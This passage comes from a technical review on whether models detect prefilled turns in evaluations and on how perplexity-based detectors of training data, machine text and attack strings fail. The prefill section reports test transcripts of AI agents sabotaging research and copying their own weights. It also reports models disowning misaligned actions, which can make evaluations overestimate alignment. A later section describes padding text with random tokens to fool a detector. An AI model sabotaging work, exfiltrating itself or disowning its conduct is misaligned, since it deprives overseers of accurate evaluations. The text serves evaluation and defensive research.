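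| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2, programming | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, chat | 74% | 54% | 66% | 73% |

On programming transcripts, reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.6 detect prefills but removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, although it had helped Opus 4.5 in the preference test. A single figure for how well a model detects prefills would therefore be misleading. In the earlier paper *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The later results support that description, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same four researchers also worked on the larger study.

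### What this means for evaluations that use prefills

A model that declines to continue a misaligned sequence of actions may have good values, or it may have treated the earlier actions as someone else's. Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaved, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights without permission. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the earlier actions, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. An evaluator could therefore overestimate how well the model would behave after starting such actions itself.

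The 88% figure doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers had no misaligned transcripts that the same model had actually written, so they couldn't measure false positives. A model might disown any bad behaviour, including its own. The ethics and power-seeking questions also show that a model can reject a prefill while still answering that the text is its own. Refusing to continue is therefore not evidence that the model detected the replacement, though detection could still explain a refusal.

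Models almost never mentioned replaced turns unless someone asked, and the Llama results show that foreign text can change a model's predictions without the model reporting it. A model's silence about a prefill therefore offers little reassurance. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that behaviour after a prefill isn't the same as a model's natural behaviour, which is a problem even for an evaluator who is sure that the model would answer "me" if asked who wrote the prefill.

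Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. Their results suggest that evaluators can imitate the tested model's style, check the raw input for hidden markers, and include genuine transcripts with the same formatting and a similar rate of success. Evaluators should ask about authorship after the behaviour they are scoring, because a warning changes that behaviour. Warning Claude Opus 4.5 in advance raised its resistance to prefills by 17 to 45 percentage points. When the earlier reply was genuine, the warning also made the model depart from it more often, in 12% of cases instead of 1%.

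These results come from models that are no longer the most capable, so newer models need their own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but mentioned the possibility of a test in its replies significantly more often than earlier models did. Susceptibility measures whether a prefill steers a model, which reflects resistance more than detection, so a model that is easier to steer could still correctly identify its own words if asked.

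## When a score is unusual, can its cause be identified?

A replaced word can make the tokens after it harder to predict, but so can an attack string, a spelling mistake or an unfamiliar language. Low surprisal is just as ambiguous. Two well-known scores use nearly the same calculation, but researchers interpret a high result on one as a sign that the text was in the model's training data, and on the other as a sign that a machine wrote it.

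### One calculation, two conclusions

Min-K%++, which tests for membership in the training data, and Fast-DetectGPT, which detects machine-written text, both standardise excess surprisal and reverse its sign. Min-K%++ does this for each token and averages the lowest 20% of the results, while Fast-DetectGPT does it once for the whole passage.

Suppose a passage has ten tokens, and the surprisal of each has a standard deviation of 2 bits. Eight tokens are 1 bit less surprising than expected and two are 2 bits more surprising. Fast-DetectGPT gives (8 − 4)/(2√10) = 0.63 and Min-K%++ gives −1. If every token becomes 1 bit less surprising, the scores rise to 2.2 and −0.5. With Fast-DetectGPT, the rise would count as evidence that a machine wrote the passage, and with Min-K%++, as evidence that the model trained on it.

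Zhang and colleagues expect training text to sit near a local peak of the model's probability. Bao and colleagues expect the same of machine-written text, because a model reproduces the collective habits of human writers, while each person writes from a particular meaning and intention. Both may be right, in which case we can't tell from a peak whether the text was in the training data or was written by a machine.

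Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under certain assumptions the best statistic for both tasks is the same likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's distribution and $P_Q$ is the true distribution of human text. For machine-written text, this follows directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the test is between those two distributions.

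The proof for training data needs stronger assumptions. It supposes that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its $N$ training texts perfectly, so that $P_M(x)$ is the share of those texts that are copies of $x$. If there are $k$ copies and people produce $x$ with probability $q$, then comparing a training set that includes $x$ on purpose with one drawn entirely at random gives

$$\frac{\Pr(k \mid x \text{ added})}{\Pr(k \mid x \text{ not added})} = \frac{k}{Nq} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

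For example, if chance alone would put two copies in the training set and the model's probability implies six, the ratio is 3.

This assumption is strong. A model that fits its training set this perfectly gives zero probability to every other text, so it can write only training texts, and the two questions become nearly the same. Real models write new text, and most train on each document only about once. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that other scores may therefore detect training data better than the ratio in practice.

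Both tests use ordinary human text as the alternative, so a high ratio is evidence against ordinary human text. Neither test compares training text with machine-written text, so a high ratio doesn't show which of the two the input is.

### How well the methods transfer

Koike and colleagues then ran 15 methods on both tasks. The membership tests used five Pythia models and five kinds of text from MIMIR, where members and non-members resemble each other. The machine-text tests used eight kinds of text generated by three open models. The methods' rankings on the two tasks correlated at 0.66, or 0.78 among the ten methods that were best at detecting membership. Binoculars, which was designed to detect machine text, had the best average on both tasks.

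These are some of the AUROCs for one setting of each task:

| Method | Original purpose | Training text (Wikipedia, Pythia 12B) | Machine text (news, GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Either | 0.565 | 0.946 |
| Min-K%++ | Training text | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Machine text | 0.629 | 0.997 |
| Binoculars | Machine text | 0.606 | 0.998 |
| Ratio to compressed size | Training text | 0.567 | 0.558 |
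| Smaller reference model | Training text | 0.585 | 0.459 |

The rankings are similar, but the levels differ greatly. Machine authorship changed these scores much more than membership did, so a very high score is better evidence that a text is machine-written or memorized than that it is ordinary training data. GPT-2 is an easy case, though. On news articles by GPT-4, both methods did poorly with a Llama model as the scorer and much better with a small Pythia model. The AUROC rose from 0.38 to 0.86 for Min-K%++ and from 0.47 to 0.88 for Fast-DetectGPT.

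Dividing surprisal by compressed size transferred badly. Koike and colleagues found that machine text in their data compressed better than human text, so surprisal and compressed size fell together and their ratio barely changed. But *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured 200 samples from another collection, in which machine text compressed less well than human text, to 59% of its original size against 54%, even though its perplexity was lower (30 against 40). Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.217 in that paper's tests, so it mostly ranked the two classes the wrong way round.

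### Machine text that looks like training data

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, put the two kinds of text in direct competition. Their target model was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. They first compared Wikipedia passages from its training data with human-written passages from outside it. Then they replaced the outside passages with machine-written continuations of the same openings. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the outside passages looked more like training data than the real training passages did:

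| Author of the outside passages | Loss | Min-K%++ | Reference model | Ratio to compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo, the target | 0.238 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

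Min-K%++ scored GPT-Neo's own writing as more like training data than real training data in about 98% of pairs. Using machine-written text as the known non-members in a membership test will therefore give misleading results.

The reference model helped when an unrelated model had written the passage. Both the target and the reference presumably assigned such text high probability, so comparing them cancelled much of the effect. The comparison could not help with the target's own output because that output, like memorised text, fits the target better than it fits any reference.

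The ratio based on compressed size appears to solve the problem here, but Naseh and Mireshghallah don't know why it worked. It may have worked because machine text compresses well, although the sample in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* contradicts that. Length could also explain the result. The ratio favours long texts, so a continuation shorter than the training passages would look less like training data regardless of who wrote it.

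### Human text that a model knows by heart

Famous human writing causes the opposite confusion. In July 2023, news outlets reported that several detectors had classified the US Constitution as machine-written. Ardito (2023) explains in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* that the Constitution's perplexity is extremely low because it appears throughout the training data, nearly always in the same words.

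Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts that models had probably memorised. Scores below 0.901 count as machine-written:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
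| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| Passage from *Harry Potter* | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

A perplexity detector would treat the last text, an unreleased Bob Dylan song, very differently from "Blowin' in the Wind", one of his best known. Binoculars accepted both because the famous song's expected surprisal was also low, though that song passed by only 0.02. The *Cosmos* passage has a perplexity close to that of *Harry Potter*, so memorisation is a less convincing explanation for its score. Perhaps its style resembles that of a language model.

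Hans and colleagues point out that flagging the Constitution is consistent with what the score measures, since a language model is likely to produce that text. Whether this is an error depends on how the flag is used. It could be useful in a search for plagiarism, but it would be harmful in a program that removes machine-written text from a training set.

### Tracing predictable text to its source

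When a model's training set is open, one can search it for the source of an unusual score. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia 6.9B continue Wikipedia passages on four technical subjects. They collected every stretch of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, then searched the training data for exact matches.

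Only 41% of the 4,701 stretches matched any passage. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long drug names recur. Of all the stretches, 21% repeated part of the prompt. About a fifth matched between 1 and 49 passages, few enough for a person to read. Those with more matches included licence terms and web-page code.

The search may have missed some matches, because its index tokenized text differently from the model. The probabilities also came from sampling at temperature 0.7. With two candidate tokens, a probability of 0.9 at that temperature corresponds to only 0.82 at temperature 1. Even so, 59% had no match, which is too many to treat near-certainty as proof of copying.

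Another check compares the probability of a continuation $s$ with and without the prefix $p$ that comes before it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the ratio $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$. If a stock phrase has a probability of 0.4 after the prefix and 0.1 without it, the ratio is 4. If a memorised phone number also has a probability of 0.4 after the prefix but one in a billion without it, the ratio is 400 million. In the paper's examples, ordinary fiction scored as low as 1.48, while web addresses, niche subjects and companies' terms and conditions scored high.

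This separates memorised text from text that is likely anywhere. Boilerplate (standard wording that many documents share) still looks memorised, and in a sense the model has memorised it. A phrase copied from the prompt should also score high, so one has to check the prompt for it separately.

### Causes and checks

For each common cause of an unusual score, the table lists a further measurement that can help identify it and what it might still be confused with. Experiments support the checks that use a second model, position, or a source search. The checks for code and new facts are inferred from how the scores work and still need testing.

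| Score | Cause | Further measurement | What can remain confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Training text | A near-identical model that did not train on it, or a search of the training data | A text seen once and a text that is merely easy |
| Low | Machine-written text | A related pair of models, or a record of how the text was produced | The scoring model's own output and its training text |
| Low | Formula, such as a licence | A search that finds many copies | A person who pasted it and a model that recited it |
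| Low | Repetition | Position: the first copy has normal surprisal and later ones do not | A person's copying and a model stuck in a loop |
| Low | Simple style | Earlier writing by the same person | Machine text in the same style, if no earlier writing exists |
| High | Optimised attack string | Position of a sustained rise, and excess surprisal | An unexpected but harmless random identifier |
| High | Another language | Language identification and a cut-off for that language | A fluent attack in that language |
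| High | Code | A parser, or a model trained on code | An attack hidden in a comment |
| High | Typing errors | Spelling correction, then a second scoring | Deliberate misspelling to avoid a filter |
| High | New facts | A second scoring with a reliable recent source in the context | A false claim that no source covers |

Some causes can't be distinguished, even in principle, from the text alone. If a person pastes the Constitution and a model recites it, the tokens are identical, so any score computed from them is too. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as an edit history. This is one reason accusations based on a detector are hard to contest. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that a detector of machine text provides nothing a person could check that is comparable to the source cited by a plagiarism checker.

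Two causes can also offset each other in a single score. Hans and colleagues found that random tokens averaged about 1.35 under Binoculars, well inside the human range. Suppose a machine-written text of 200 tokens has a total surprisal of 480 nats and a total cross-entropy of 600, which gives a score of 0.80. Appending 20 random tokens with a total surprisal of 270 and a total cross-entropy of 200 raises the score to 750/800 = 0.94, and the detector classifies the whole text as human. Scoring the text in windows would reveal both parts.

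### What an alarm is worth

Earlier examples showed that most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take 10,000 inputs, a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
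|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 | 90 | 840 | 89% |
| 1% | 75 | 99 | 174 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 | 99.9 | 107.4 | 7% |

Every row of the table uses the same detector. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, say that anyone who deploys a detector of machine text has to consider both its false-negative and its false-positive rate. The table shows that the frequency of real cases can matter as much as either rate. The percentage that a detector displays does not give the figure in the last column. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the chance that a machine wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written.

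The average also hides differences between kinds of input. In the 1% row, suppose that 5% of both attacks and harmless inputs contain code, and that the detector flags 15% of harmless code. Code then accounts for about 74 of the 99 false alarms but fewer than 4 of the 75 attacks caught. An alarm is therefore right only 5% of the time when the input contains code, compared with 74% of the time otherwise. Checking for code doesn't detect attacks, but it helps a reviewer judge how likely an alarm is to be right.

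A second detector can help too, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that an input is an attack are about 1 to 13 after one alarm. To raise them to 9 to 1, the second detector must be about 120 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless input, for example by catching 60% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Two perplexity filters would not achieve this, because the same code and misspellings would set off both. Acting whenever any one detector flags an input would produce even more false alarms. In the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, 89 of the 91 human-written essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

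The absence of an alarm is limited evidence that an input is not an attack. In the 1% row, 25 of the 9,826 unflagged inputs are attacks, so the probability of an attack falls from 1% to 0.25% when no alarm is raised. If the missed attacks are mainly fluent ones, the probability of a fluent attack has hardly changed.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful when the response takes little effort and is easy to reverse. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer finds one attack in about 14 alarms, compared with one in 1,000 inputs chosen at random. An operator can run a slower classifier on the flagged inputs, or ask the user to confirm before an assistant sends money or private data. The number of alarms is also useful. If a service normally has 174 a day, with random variation of about 13, a day with 300 means something has changed. The cause could be an attack or new customers who write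 in another language.

Punishing someone because of an alarm is different, especially after repeated screening. Ardito calculates that if errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 1%, an honest student who submits 70 pieces of work has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag. If a student's style causes the errors, fewer students are flagged, but the same ones are flagged repeatedly, which can look like confirmation. Ardito describes a student who was falsely accused in April 2023 and proved her innocence with the drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically.
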